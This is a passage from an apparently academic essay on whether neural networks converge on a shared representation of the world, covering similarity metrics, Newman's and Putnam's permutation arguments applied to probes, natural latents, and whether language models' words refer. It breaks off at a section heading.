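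Part of the explanation Huh and colleagues offer is that fewer representations can serve many tasks than can serve a few. They also have a formal argument, which Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, set out and criticise. The argument treats the world as a sequence of discrete events and assumes that every sensor gives each kind of event its own distinct observation. It then uses pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more often two events a and b occur together than chance would produce:

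PMI(a, b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ].

A sensor of this kind only renames the events, so it leaves their probabilities unchanged, and the table of PMI values is the same for images as for text. Some training methods make the inner products of a network's activations approximate this table. With enough data and capacity, networks trained this way on images and on text would therefore have the same inner products.

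Real sensors do not meet the assumption. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that touch can convey an object's shape but not its colour. For a network that learns from touch, a red cup and a blue cup are the same event, and merging them changes the table. The argument therefore works only if all the sensors divide the world equally finely, and choosing how finely to divide it is part of choosing a description. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that researchers still disagree about what the representations are supposed to converge to.

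### What remains after recalibration

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that similarity scores can rise with network size even when the networks have nothing in common. Many earlier studies used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares all the inner products at once instead of lists of neighbours. For unrelated networks with d activations and n inputs, CKA grows roughly in proportion to d/n, so wider networks look more alike. Depth has a similar effect because researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Networks with 12 and 32 layers require 384 comparisons, and more comparisons make a high score by chance more likely.

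To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that each went with a random picture. They repeated the whole calculation on many such shuffles, including the search for the best layers. If τ is the value that only about 5 per cent of the shuffled scores exceed, a raw score s with a maximum of 1 becomes

s′ = max( (s − τ)/(1 − τ), 0 ).

For example, a raw score of 0.30 becomes 0.07 if τ is 0.25, and 0 if τ is 0.35.

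Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. A correlation of 0.45 is still some trend, but they saw no systematic rise in the corrected CKA scores as models grew. Even among close neighbours, the distances did not match. They conclude that networks converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on how far apart those inputs are, and they call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

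In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) doubt that even the neighbours match closely. In a collection of 1,024 pictures, two models may choose the same neighbour only because nothing closer is available. When they enlarged the collection to 15 million, the overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Models of the same kind kept agreeing with each other as the collection grew, so its size alone does not explain the fall. With more to choose from, a vision model might match a photograph of a car with another car in the same pose, while a language model matches the photograph's caption with one about the same model of car.

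An overlap of 0.008 is still far above the overlap expected by chance, which is less than one in a million for a collection that large. But as Koepke and colleagues point out, identical representations would agree at every level of detail. The overlap held steady only when they let the number of neighbours grow to 1 per cent of the collection. They conclude that vision and language models share broad categories but arrange the contents of each category differently. This finding also affects the Aristotelian hypothesis, because ten neighbours out of 1,024 is about 1 per cent.

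These disagreements are partly about what to compare. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) defines every alignment test as a comparison based on one relation among the inputs, such as neighbour lists or distances. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the conflicting measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale. The question of whether two networks have the same structure therefore has no answer until someone chooses a relation, just as the question of whether Othello-GPT represents the board linearly had no answer until someone chose the labels.

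### Mapping pictures onto words

In 2024, Li, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues, in *Do Vision and Language Models Share Concepts?*, tried to translate directly between the two kinds of model. (This is Jiaang Li, not the Li of the Othello experiments.) They represented each concept twice. One vector averaged a vision model's activations over photographs of the concept, and the other averaged a language model's activations over Wikipedia sentences that mention it. With the picture vectors in a matrix A and the word vectors in B, they looked for the matrix R that would

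minimise ‖RA − B‖ subject to RᵀR = I.

The condition allows R to rotate or reflect the picture vectors but not to stretch them, so R preserves every distance.

The researchers fitted R on 70 per cent of the concepts and tested it on the rest, with 79,059 words as possible answers. For the best pair of models, the right word was among the 100 nearest 64 per cent of the time, among the ten nearest about a third of the time, and the nearest about 5 per cent of the time. With shuffled word vectors, the right word was among the 100 nearest only 0.11 per cent of the time, and with a mapping based only on word length and frequency, 0.6 per cent. Across fourteen vision models and fourteen language models, larger language models generally did better. Words with several meanings were harder to match, which is expected if averaging over sentences blends the meanings.

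Li and colleagues argue that only the world can explain the similarity, because the vision and language models learned from independent data. But the best vision models learned to sort photographs into classes that people had chosen. The researchers put more weight on models that learned without class labels, by filling in hidden parts of images, and the best of these reached about 55 per cent. Yet even these models learned from ImageNet, whose photographs people had selected by concept. The test also needed labels, because averaging over photographs of lemons requires knowing which photographs show lemons.

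The researchers also tried to find the mapping without any matched pairs of pictures and words, but every method failed. Ramidi and Scharp describe a later method, by Schnaus and colleagues, that needs no pairs. It classified 51.1 per cent of images correctly in a collection with ten classes, where guessing would give 10 per cent. Structure alone can therefore identify some concepts, at least when there are few to choose from.

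### Newman's objection

Even if a future method worked perfectly without any pairs, the claim that a network has the same structure as the world could still be almost empty. Newman gave the reason when he argued against Russell's idea that we can know only the structure of the external world.

Take three internal states, a, b and c, with a relation R that holds from a to b and from b to c:

R = {(a, b), (b, c)}.

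Now take any three things, such as a kettle, a cat and the Moon. Some relation among them has exactly the same structure:

1. Let f assign the kettle to a, the cat to b and the Moon to c.
2. Let R′ hold from one thing to another exactly when R holds between the corresponding states. Then R′ = {(kettle, cat), (cat, Moon)}.
3. For any states x and y, R holds from x to y if and only if R′ holds from f(x) to f(y). This is what it means for two structures to be the same.

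The proof works for any three things and any choice of R. Three things form nine ordered pairs, counting each thing paired with itself, so there are 2⁹ = 512 possible relations among them. At least one of the 512 has the same pattern as the three states, whatever that pattern is. So if some relation in the world matches the network's, we can conclude only that the world contains at least three things. The same argument works for a million states and a million things. Hilary Putnam later used similar reassignments in an argument about what words refer to.

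### Fixing the relation in advance

The objection depends on leaving the relation unspecified. Evaluators face the same problem with probes, and they avoid trivial success by restricting the class of readouts. They can restrict relations too.

Li, Karamolegkou and colleagues (2023) give this reply in *Structural Similarities Between Language Models and Neural Response Measurements*, which compares language models with brain scans of people taking in stories. After they fitted a mapping from the scans to a model's word vectors, the right word was among the ten nearest in up to about 25 per cent of cases. Chance was below 1 per cent for the Harry Potter text, and simple word vectors reached less than 7 per cent. They had specified the relation on both sides as closeness between vectors, a remedy they credit to Newman. The result is not trivial, because the models and the scans could have failed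 to match.

The reply works well here because both sides are lists of numbers. A house has no activations, so someone has to decide which relation among places should correspond to closeness in the network. Suppose the shelf stands against the wall between the living room and the kitchen. The sink is just behind that wall, but the robot has to drive a long way round to reach it. Suppose also that driving distances produce the camera network's neighbour lists, and straight-line distances produce the microphone network's. The overlap scores are then:

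| Network | Against driving distances | Against straight-line distances |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Microphone | 0.8 | 1.0 |

Both relations exist in the house regardless of what anyone thinks, and each network matches one of them perfectly, so neither score is wrong. The evaluator no longer has to label each place with coordinates, but still has to choose the places and the kind of distance. Those choices define a modelling function φ that maps the house to a set of distances instead of a set of positions.

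### Correspondences that a system uses

The robot's behaviour may show which relation matters. In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Williams (2025) argues that a correspondence makes something a representation only if the system exploits that correspondence to succeed at a task.

One condition, which Williams calls causal sensitivity, is that later processing must respond to the internal relation. If slight differences in colour between someone's neurons happened to match something outside the brain, they would represent nothing, because nothing in the brain responds to the colour of neurons. The other condition, success relevance, is that success must depend on how well the correspondence holds. Distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might happen to match the distances between asteroids in another galaxy,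 but this would not explain how the frog catches flies.

If a robot vacuum cleaner plans routes by stepping from one neighbouring activation to the next, it succeeds because neighbouring activations represent places a short drive apart. If they represented places that were close only in a straight line, the robot would try to drive through walls. The evaluator can therefore justify comparing the activations by driving distance, because the robot's route planning depends on it.

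*Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) provides evidence that comes closer to this standard than neighbour overlap does. It reports "model stitching" experiments, which connect part of one trained network to part of another through a simple mapping. Several pairs of good models could still plan after stitching, although the results also depended on the models' architecture.

Language models are harder to assess because their activations may correspond to the world only as a side effect. Williams discusses models whose activations for colour words are arranged somewhat like the colours themselves. The models may be using patterns in how people write about colours, and those patterns happen to resemble the colours. Another case provides some evidence of causal sensitivity. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick found that some models turn a country into its capital by adding a particular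 vector to the activations. When the researchers added that vector themselves, it could turn "China" into "Beijing", but it had no effect in 37 per cent of cases.

Success relevance also depends on how someone describes the task. Suppose Poland moves its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone has heard. A language model that still answers "Warsaw" fails if its task is to name the capital, but succeeds if it is to predict what people write. Williams uses the model's training to settle which task applies. Training on text rewards likely words, whereas later training on human ratings can reward true answers. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) also calls for a task-based analysis, because similarity scores cannot show whether a representation's content is "a face" or "a face or a face-like outlet".

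### Why separate networks might agree

Networks may agree because they learn from similar data. Different language models are trained on much of the same web text, and vision models learn mostly from photographs that people took of things that interested them. Adding satellite images, medical scans and protein structures would broaden the data, but people also designed the instruments that collect these data and chose their targets and resolution. Physicists describe different scales with theories that do not always connect smoothly, so data from more scales might produce several useful descriptions instead of one.

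Ramidi and Scharp accept that independently trained networks share a structure, but they distinguish this from the stronger claim that the structure is accurate. They reject the strongest claim, that it is the fundamental structure of reality, which they attribute to Huh and colleagues. In one of their examples, the word "dragon" is close to "serpent" and "monster" in both English and Portuguese, and pictures of dragons resemble pictures of serpents, although dragons don't exist. They attribute the shared structure to patterns in human experience, which people reproduce when they write, draw and take photographs.

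The dragon example shows that networks can agree about something that does not exist. It is a weaker objection to a modest version of the hypothesis, which *The Concept of Representation in ML* also considers. In this version, networks converge on a model of whatever generated their data, including people who tell stories about dragons.

Agreement can still be evidence of something real. If two witnesses who have never met describe the same accident, it probably happened. The world also partly shapes human experience, which is why maps can be recovered from word statistics. If networks with different sensors and designs agree, and one can plan with another's activations, they have most plausibly learned the same real patterns. The evidence would be stronger if their data came from sources with less in common. But even then, agreement would not show that these are the only patterns, as the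 two kinds of distance in the house illustrate.

John Wentworth's work on "natural latents" offers a more exact account of when learners have to agree. Let X₁ and X₂ be two parts of a system. A variable Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: given Λ, the parts carry no further information about each other, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ).
- Redundancy: either part alone is enough to work out Λ, so Λ = f(X₁) = g(X₂) for some functions f and g.

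For example, suppose two people each toss the same bent coin ten thousand times. We can estimate the coin's bias almost exactly from either set of results. Once we know the bias, we can learn nothing more about one set from the other. The bias is therefore approximately a natural latent.

Suppose that two networks have learned natural latents Λ and Λ′ for the same parts, with the same probabilities. By redundancy, we can calculate Λ′ from X₁ alone or from X₂ alone. By mediation, X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ, so the two calculated values are also independent given Λ. But they are always equal, and a quantity can be independent of itself only if it is constant, so Λ′ has only one possible value given Λ. The same argument works in the other direction, so each network's variable determines the other's, whatever format each network uses.

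This result escapes Newman's objection because it fixes the relation as statistical dependence between particular observations, but someone still has to choose the observations. If the vacuum cleaner takes two photographs of the same room a second apart, both show whether the light is on, so the natural latent includes the room and the lighting. If it takes them weeks apart, the lighting in one doesn't help predict the lighting in the other, so the natural latent is only the room. Wentworth also expects the world to be full of natural latents that match human concepts, but this is an empirical hypothesis that the proof does not establish.

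### Invariance as a criterion of truth

*Against All Likelihood* (Lopez-Paz, 2026) argues that we should judge a statement by whether it stays the same across relevant changes of situation, not by how probable it is. If the claim that Berlin is the capital of France appears often enough in a language model's training text, the model will assign it a high probability. But we would have reason to believe it only if radio, newspapers, teachers and encyclopedias agreed. By this standard, agreement between two networks trained on the same text is weak evidence that they are right. Lopez-Paz similarly argues that asking one model the same question in many contexts cannot expose an error that runs through its whole training corpus.

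The idea comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who defined an objective fact as one that is invariant under all "admissible" transformations. In special relativity, for instance, an object's length depends on how fast the observer is moving relative to it. All observers nevertheless agree on the space-time interval between two events,

ds² = c²dt² − dx² − dy² − dz².

On a floor plan, the robot's coordinates change when the engineer measures from another corner, but the distances between places do not. What counts as objective depends on which transformations we allow:

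| Allowed transformations | What stays the same |
|---|---|
| Moving and turning the axes | Distances, angles, and left and right |
| The same, plus mirror images | Distances and angles |
| The same, plus changes of scale | Angles and ratios of distances |
| Any one-to-one reassignment of places | Only the number of places |

The last row is Newman's result again. The list of allowed transformations therefore determines much of what a description would otherwise determine. Lopez-Paz accepts that someone has to select the transformations and, like Nozick, expects scientists to revise the list as they discover new facts. This plausibly describes how science finds good descriptions, but an evaluator scoring a network today has to start from some list.

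Lopez-Paz also discusses invariant risk minimisation, a training method that looks for relationships that hold in every environment. In one example, X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂, and a number e sets how noisy the environment is. The best weight for predicting Y from X₁ is always 1. The best weight for predicting it from X₂ is

e² / (e² + 1/2),

which is 0.67 when e is 1 and 0.89 when e is 2. The method should therefore choose X₁, although Lopez-Paz reports only limited evidence that it beats ordinary training in practice. Invariance alone would not be enough even in this example. A predictor that always answers 0 is perfectly invariant and useless, so the method must also keep the prediction error low, and it measures that error against the labels Y.

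## Whether labels can be tied to the world: Putnam's permutation argument

Measuring error against labels assumes that each label refers to something in particular. If the engineer writes "kitchen" beside a photograph, the word has to refer to the kitchen and not the hall. Hilary Putnam argued that the truth of everything people say does not by itself determine what their words refer to.

In *Realism and Reason*, Putnam (1977) called metaphysical realism incoherent. He took the view to include the claims that each word has one definite link to some part of the world and that even an ideal theory that passes every possible test might be false.

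### Three objects and one predicate

Button's *The Limits of Realism* (2013) illustrates the simplest version of the argument with a theory of three sentences: "Ajax is a cat", "Betty is a cat" and "Chad is not a cat". Suppose the world contains only a ginger cat, a black cat and a cherry. We swap the objects that the names stand for and adjust "is a cat" to match.

| Expression | Usually stands for | After the swap |
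|---|---|---|
| "Ajax" | The ginger cat | The black cat |
| "Betty" | The black cat | The cherry |
| "Chad" | The cherry | The ginger cat |
| "is a cat" | The ginger cat and the black cat | The black cat and the cherry |

After the swap, "is a cat" applies only to the black cat and the cherry. "Ajax is a cat" is still true because "Ajax" refers to the black cat, and "Betty is a cat" is true because "Betty" refers to the cherry. "Chad is not a cat" is true because "Chad" refers to the ginger cat, to which "is a cat" does not apply.

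The method is general. Let π be any rule that sends each object to an object, with no two going to the same one and none left out. If a name stood for a, it now stands for π(a), and if a predicate applied to the objects in a set S, it now applies to those in π(S). Then

a is in S if and only if π(a) is in π(S).

The same holds for relations, which apply to pairs of objects. Sentences built with "and", "not" or "something" get their truth values from simpler ones, so those don't change either. Three objects allow 3! = 6 such rules, counting the one that changes nothing, so six schemes of reference make the same sentences true. Adding more sentences about cats wouldn't settle which scheme is correct, because every sentence keeps its truth value under the swap. Newman's objection to Russell relied on leaving a relation unspecified, whereas Putnam's argument applies to every name and predicate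 in the language.

One might object that a sentence should also keep its truth value in situations that never happened. In 1981, Putnam constructed an example that meets this requirement, using two invented words, "cat\*" and "mat\*", that apply to different things in different situations. *The Hole Argument and Putnam's Paradox* (Cheng and Read, 2026) sets out the example.

| Situation | "cat\*" applies to | "mat\*" applies to | "A cat is on a mat" | "A cat\* is on a mat\*" |
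|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cat is on a mat and a cherry is on a tree | Cherries | Trees | True | True |
| A cat is on a mat but no cherry is on a tree | Cats | Mats | True | True |
| No cat is on a mat | Cherries | Quarks | False | False |

The last entry is false because no cherry is ever on a quark. Someone who used "cat" to mean cat\* and "mat" to mean mat\* would therefore agree with everyone else, in every possible situation, about whether "A cat is on a mat" is true. In the actual world, which has both cats on mats and cherries on trees, this person would be talking about cherries and trees.

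Names are harder to reinterpret in this way. Button describes Vann McGee's proposal that a name must stand for the same object in every situation where that object exists. If "Ajax" stands for the black cat after the swap, it stands for nothing in a situation where the ginger cat exists but the black cat was never born. McGee's condition rules out many swaps, but it requires more than that sentences keep their truth values.

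### Why an ideal theory would have to be true

Putnam's 1977 argument is more ambitious, and aims to show that an ideal theory could not be false:

1. The theory is consistent and implies that there are infinitely many things. Assume that the world does contain infinitely many.
2. By a theorem of logic, some collection of objects with as many members as the world has relations that make every sentence of the theory true. The objects may be numbers.
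3. Pair these objects one to one with the things in the world, and transfer the relations along the pairing.
4. Under the resulting interpretation, which Putnam calls SAT, the theory is true of the world.

A realist can reply that SAT is not the intended interpretation. Putnam then asks what makes any other interpretation the intended one, since SAT fits every observation and every principle in the theory.

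Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, points out that the same steps work for any consistent theory, even a bad one, as long as the world has enough things in it. Lewis treats the result as a paradox, because people can plainly be wrong about the world in ways that have nothing to do with how many things it contains. Putnam didn't think that "cat" might really mean cherries either, and Button stresses that he used this absurd consequence as a reason to reject the realist's picture.

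### The same swap applied to a probe

The same steps apply to probes, although Putnam was not writing about them. Suppose the vacuum cleaner has taken five photographs and a probe names the room in each. The swap replaces "kitchen" with "hall", "hall" with "bedroom" and "bedroom" with "kitchen" in both the labels and the readout.

| Photograph | Label | Readout | Label after the swap | Readout after the swap |
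|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Kitchen | Kitchen | Hall | Hall |
| 2 | Kitchen | Hall | Hall | Bedroom |
| 3 | Hall | Hall | Bedroom | Bedroom |
| 4 | Bedroom | Bedroom | Kitchen | Kitchen |
| 5 | Hall | Hall | Bedroom | Bedroom |

The accuracy is 80 per cent both times. If y is the label and g(z) the readout, then

π(g(z)) = π(y) if and only if g(z) = y,

so every match stays a match and every error stays an error. Requiring a linear probe makes no difference, because the engineer can carry out the swap by reordering the rows in the probe's table of weights.

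Swapping only the readout would reduce the accuracy to zero. The score therefore depends on whether the words in the readout match the words in the labels, but not on what the words refer to. The engineer could also leave the columns alone and take "kitchen" to mean the hall throughout, which is closer to what Putnam does. The score could not change then, because the columns would be the same.

This can cause trouble in practice because datasets often store labels as 0, 1 and 2. If somebody loses the key, a probe can still score 100 per cent, but the score doesn't show which number means the kitchen. To find that out, somebody would have to look at the photographs.

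Fewer swaps leave the score unchanged when the labels are numerical. In a room 500 cm wide, a label of 140 and a reading of 143 become 360 and 357 if the engineer measures from the opposite wall, and the error is still 3 cm. Most other reshuffles of the positions would change the error. To preserve the score under any reshuffle, the engineer would also have to reinterpret "distance", just as Putnam reinterprets every predicate.

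Some facts stay true under every swap. Sher notes in *The model-theoretic argument* that no permutation changes the meaning of "identical", "something" or a number word. In the example, photographs 1 and 2 still share a label after the swap, and there are still three different labels. R-IB and D-IB depend only on facts of this kind.

An accuracy score alone therefore does not fix what a label refers to, but something else may. Sher makes the same point about theories. A theory treated as only a list of sentences marked true or false cannot determine what its words refer to, but people don't normally have to treat their theories that way. Sher adds that logicians designed model theory to identify what follows from what, so they made it ignore what particular words like "cat" refer to. It would be surprising if it could also recover what those words refer to.

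### Causal links and "just more theory"

Causation is an obvious candidate for what ties "cat" to cats. Cats cause people to say "cat", and cherries normally don't. Button formulates this as a constraint that an intended interpretation must respect the appropriate causal connections between words and objects, which the swapped interpretation fails to do. The connection is easy to trace for the engineer's labels, because the engineer saw the robot in the kitchen and wrote "kitchen".

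Button mentions two limits. Causal links cannot tie labels to things that cause nothing, and many philosophers believe numbers cause nothing. It is also notoriously difficult to say which causal links are appropriate. For example, the label "kitchen" has a causal link to the room, but also to its tiled floor and to the light that reached the engineer's eyes.

Putnam objects more generally that how "causes" refers is as much of a puzzle as how "cat" does. Suppose we add to the theory the sentence "'Cat' refers to the animals that cause people to say 'cat'". We can extend the swap to every word in that sentence, so that "causes" relates π(x) to π(y) whenever x causes y. The sentence remains true, but "cat" still doesn't mean cats. The causal account is "just more theory", and can be reinterpreted like the rest.

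Lewis replies that this confuses a constraint with a sentence that describes it. The constraint requires an interpretation to respect the causal links, not to make a sentence about them true. Suppose the engineer's notes include the sentence "I wrote each label in the room it names". We could reinterpret every word of that sentence and keep it true, but this would not change where the engineer was standing when writing each label.

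Lewis also explains why Putnam's objection seems hard to answer. Whenever someone explains what fixes reference, a challenger can ask what fixes the reference of the words in the explanation. The respondent can only offer more words and so never wins, but the explanation may still be correct. Lewis finds a more serious reason for the objection, the idea that people establish reference entirely by stipulation. If they did, any constraint on reference would be one more thing they say. He concludes that this idea is false, because what people say and think does not by itself settle what they refer to.

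According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Challenges to Metaphysical Realism* (2001), debate over the argument reached something of a stand-off, although most philosophers appear to side with Lewis. The encyclopedia also reports Michael Resnik's objection to Putnam's assumption that an interpretation meets every condition we could impose if it makes all the theory's sentences true. Resnik objects that some conditions cannot be stated in the theory. For example, a consistent theory that includes arithmetic cannot define truth for its own sentences, so it cannot state the condition that they are all true. Igor Douven, Barry Taylor and Button have since defended Putnam's argument, and the encyclopedia leaves open whether they succeed.

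Lewis's distinction is convincing, and it shows that reference can be definite even if no theory can guarantee this from within. But it leaves open which constraint fixes reference. An engineer who wants to know whether "kitchen" refers to the room or to its floor still needs an account of which causal links determine what the label refers to.

### Natural properties

Lewis looked for the constraint in the things referred to rather than in causes. Following a suggestion by G. H. Merrill, he proposed that some classes are better suited to be the meanings of words because they match real similarities and differences in nature. The class of cats is fairly well suited, much more so than the class containing the black cat and the cherry, so an interpretation that assigns the second class to "is a cat" is a poor one.

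For Lewis, classes are natural to different degrees. The most natural are those of fundamental physics, such as things with a certain mass or charge. Other classes are less natural the longer the chain of definitions needed to reach them from the physical ones. The class of cats needs a long chain, but a random assortment of objects would need a far longer one. The correct interpretation strikes the best balance between using natural classes and making people's total theory true. An ideal theory could then be false, because the interpretations that make it true may all rely on very unnatural classes.

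Putnam called this talk of elite classes "spooky" and "medieval-sounding". Button objects more specifically that two separate sets of properties might each describe the world completely, and that it is unclear how anyone could find out how natural a property is. Nothing guarantees that exactly one interpretation will come out best.

Lewis accepted that reference may be moderately indeterminate. He thought, for example, that the parts of a rabbit might be nearly as suitable a referent for a word as the whole rabbit.

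For the vacuum cleaner, naturalness would exclude the reading in which "kitchen" means the kitchen on weekdays and the hall at weekends. It helps much less with the cases that trouble evaluators, because rooms and tiled floors are both reasonable things to have a word for, and so are distance from a wall and distance from a charging station.

### Speaking one's own language

In a paper that shares Lewis's title, van Fraassen (1997), in *Putnam's Paradox*, argues that the puzzle disappears for people who are discussing their own language. Putnam invites us to match words with pieces of the world, as though we could stand back and choose among the possible matchings. Van Fraassen replies with a dilemma:

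- If we cannot describe the things in the world, we cannot specify any matching between them and our words.
- If we can describe them, we can also say which matchings are wrong. Any matching that gives "cat" something other than the cats is wrong.

He illustrates this with a language whose only predicate is "water" and the theory that, for every number N, at least N things are water and at least N are not. The theory is consistent, so in a world of infinitely many things some interpretation makes it true. But if the world contains only finitely many water molecules, and every sample of water is a collection of them, there are only finitely many samples. The theory is then false, because "water" means water, and an interpretation that makes the theory true does so only by giving the word a different meaning.

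Van Fraassen calls a sentence like "'Cat' denotes cats" a pragmatic tautology. It could have been false, since English might have developed so that "cat" meant rats, but nobody who uses the word can coherently deny it. A Dutch speaker learning English can sensibly ask, in Dutch, whether "cat" is a word for cats, but an English speaker who asks this in English already has the answer.

Cheng and Read consider whether a critic could revive the puzzle by inventing a new language to describe how English words match the world. They point out that the critic would face the same question about the new language and would need another language to answer it, and so on without end. They find van Fraassen's solution persuasive for this reason.

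The solution removes a doubt without explaining how words came to refer. Van Fraassen leaves that question to scientists who study how languages develop. This seems fair, but then he and a defender of causal links are not really competing, since a scientific account of how "cat" came to mean cats would presumably mention speakers' contact with cats.

His reply also works only for a language one already speaks. He accepts that anthropologists who have only recordings of an unknown language may never arrive at a single correct translation. The label "kitchen" belongs to the engineer's own language, so there is no real question whether it means kitchens. But the activations are like the unknown language, so the engineer can sensibly ask whether one of them stands for the kitchen, and needs evidence to answer.

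### Whether a language model's words refer

Language models complicate this division because they output English words, but it is disputed whether they use those words as speakers do. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2024) examine the argument that a model trained only on text cannot produce words that refer to anything.

They compare ants that happen to leave a trail in the sand resembling the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" with a student called Luke, who has just read that sentence and texts it to a friend. Luke knows nothing else about Peano, but he has still said something about him, which is false because Gödel proved the theorem, whereas the ants have said nothing.

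If a name referred to whoever best fits the speaker's beliefs, Luke's "Peano" would refer to Gödel, and Luke's message would be true. Saul Kripke and Putnam had used cases like this to argue that reference depends partly on a word's history. Luke's word refers to Peano because a chain of earlier uses connects it to him. Similarly, the word "elm" refers to elms even when used by people who cannot tell an elm from a beech, partly because they rely on experts who can.

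Mandelkern and Linzen apply this to language models. People wrote the training text using words whose histories connected them to things, so the text is more than a set of bare shapes. A model trained on it may inherit those connections even if it has no way of discovering them. Mandelkern and Linzen do not claim to have proved this, and they leave open whether a model belongs to a community of speakers in the right way and whether it needs some minimal intention to use words as that community does.

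In *Language Models and Externalism* (2025), Ostertag replied that a word's history alone is not enough to determine what it refers to. The history of "water" explains why it refers to H₂O and not to some other liquid found only on a distant planet. But it doesn't explain why "water" refers to H₂O and not to oxygen, because oxygen was also present wherever people used the word for H₂O.

Ostertag notes that chemists don't consistently reserve "water" for pure samples, so their usage doesn't settle the matter. A chemist who asks for warm water to heat a reaction uses the word less strictly than one running an experiment sensitive to isotopes. Ostertag also points out that Kripke's account was never purely causal, because it requires each person who picks up a name to intend to use it for the same thing as the person they learned it from. Ostertag accepts that a model's words could refer if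 it had such intentions, or if reference did not require them, but doubts that either is true.

Mandelkern and Linzen had already listed intentions as an open question, so the two papers are closer than they first seem. Ostertag's example shows that a word's history is not enough to fix what it refers to, for people or for models. Part of what is missing may come from how words relate to one another. English text uses "water" and "oxygen" very differently, and language models learn such differences well. By Putnam's argument, these relations could never fix reference alone. But history narrows the candidates to things that were present when people used the word, and the relations may then be enough to separate water from oxygen.

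The engineer's label "kitchen" has the same problem as "water", because the tiled floor was present every time the engineer wrote it. The engineer can settle what the label refers to by saying that a kitchen with a new wooden floor would still be a kitchen. A language model can produce the same sentence, but that settles what its own word "kitchen" refers to only if the model is using the word and not, like the ants, just leaving a trail that people can read.

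## Whether the world has a preferred description

Even after an engineer has settled what "kitchen" refers to, dividing the house into rooms is still a choice. Another engineer might divide it by the strength of its wireless reception, and both could label every photograph correctly. If one way of dividing up the world were objectively better than the rest, evaluators could score networks against that description and treat all others as substitutes. Putnam thought none was, and one of his arguments starts with counting objects.

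### Three objects or seven

In *Irrealism and Deconstruction*, a lecture in the Gifford Archives, Putnam imagines a world of three "atoms", two black and one red. Someone who counts only atoms will find three objects. Someone who also counts every combination of atoms as an object will find seven. If the black atoms are a and b and the red one is c, the longer list is

a, b, c, a+b, a+c, b+c, a+b+c.

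In general, n atoms give 2ⁿ − 1 objects, because each atom is either in a combination or not, and the combination with no atoms doesn't count.

Putnam considers both counts true of the same situation. He thinks it is an illusion that "object" has a sense independent of what we decide to count, and he calls this conceptual relativity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he accepts that electrons would remain if humans disappeared, so he does not mean that things depend on people for their existence.

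The obvious reply is that the two counts answer different questions. In the encyclopedia's version of the story, Ernie counts three objects in a bag of three coins, and Maxi counts seven. If Ernie is counting only ordinary objects and Maxi is also counting their combinations, they disagree no more than two people who look into a cupboard, one counting six shoes and the other three pairs. Each can also restate what the other believes. In Putnam's world, three of the seven objects are partly red and partly black. Someone who counts only atoms can say instead that there are three ways to combine the red atom with one or more black ones.

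Putnam agrees that the two sides use their words differently and so don't contradict each other. He only denies that we must decide whether the words also differ in "meaning", a notion he thinks wasn't designed for such cases.

Some philosophers still see a real disagreement. Peter van Inwagen objects that a world with three simple things and nothing else cannot also contain seven things. Theodore Sider believes that "there is" has one best meaning. He considers the question of whether particles arranged like a table make up a further object, the table, as serious as the question of whether there is life on other planets. Eli Hirsch replies that "there is" has many equally good meanings, and that each side should interpret the other's sentences so that they come out true. Critics ask how people who deny the extra objects can interpret the other side's sentences this way without admitting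 that those objects exist.

An evaluator can score a network without settling this dispute. Suppose the vacuum cleaner's camera images show between one and five coins on the floor, each number equally often, and the network stores the number exactly. A linear probe trained on Ernie's labels reaches an R² of 1. Maxi's labels for the same images are 1, 3, 7, 15 and 31, and the best linear probe for these reaches 0.87. The second score is lower because 2ⁿ − 1 is not a linear function of n. It would be the same whether van Inwagen or Hirsch is right, so it isn't evidence against the existence of combinations of coins.

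### When one description translates into another

Putnam also takes examples from geometry and physics. Mathematicians can treat points as the smallest parts of space, or as limits, which they define as sets of ever smaller spheres around the same centre. A statement such as "between any two points on a line there is a third" has a counterpart about sets of spheres, and both are true. In quantum field theory, physicists can describe the same system as a combination of field states or of particle states. Putnam regards both descriptions as legitimate ways of talking about one real system.

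The modelling function φ makes it possible to say what such a translation requires. Two descriptions φ₁ and φ₂ translate into each other if there are functions t and u such that

φ₂(w) = t(φ₁(w)) and φ₁(w) = u(φ₂(w)) for every state of the world w.

| First description | Second description | Does the first determine the second? | Does the second determine the first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of coins, n | Number of coins and combinations, m | Yes, m = 2ⁿ − 1 | Yes, n = log₂(m + 1) |
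| Othello discs as black or white, with the turn | Discs as mine or yours, with the turn | Yes | Yes |
| Fourteen terrain classes | Five terrain classes | Yes | No |
| Driving distance between two places | Straight-line distance between them | No | No |

When the translation works in both directions, a reading is exactly right under one description if and only if its translation is exactly right under the other. Translation therefore does not change the share of exactly right answers, but it may change the average error. If three coins translate to the label 7 and four coins to 15, a reading of four coins when there are three is off by 1 as a count and by 8 as a label.

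Two descriptions can both be correct even if neither translates into the other. For example, an engineer can record both the driving distance and the straight-line distance between two places. But a network may represent one and not the other, so a good score on driving distance is little evidence that it also represents straight-line distance.

Sometimes it is unclear whether a translation is complete. The encyclopedia's example is Cinderella's carriage, which turns into a pumpkin at midnight. If time consists only of intervals, the carriage exists up to midnight, the pumpkin exists afterwards, and there is nothing to add. If time also contains instants, we can ask which of the two exists at midnight. Either the first description misses a fact, or the question is an artefact of the second description. The same problem arises when the vacuum cleaner crosses from the kitchen to the hall at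 noon. An engineer who wants a label for that exact instant must stipulate one, because no clock or camera is precise enough to settle it.

### Goodman's argument from motion

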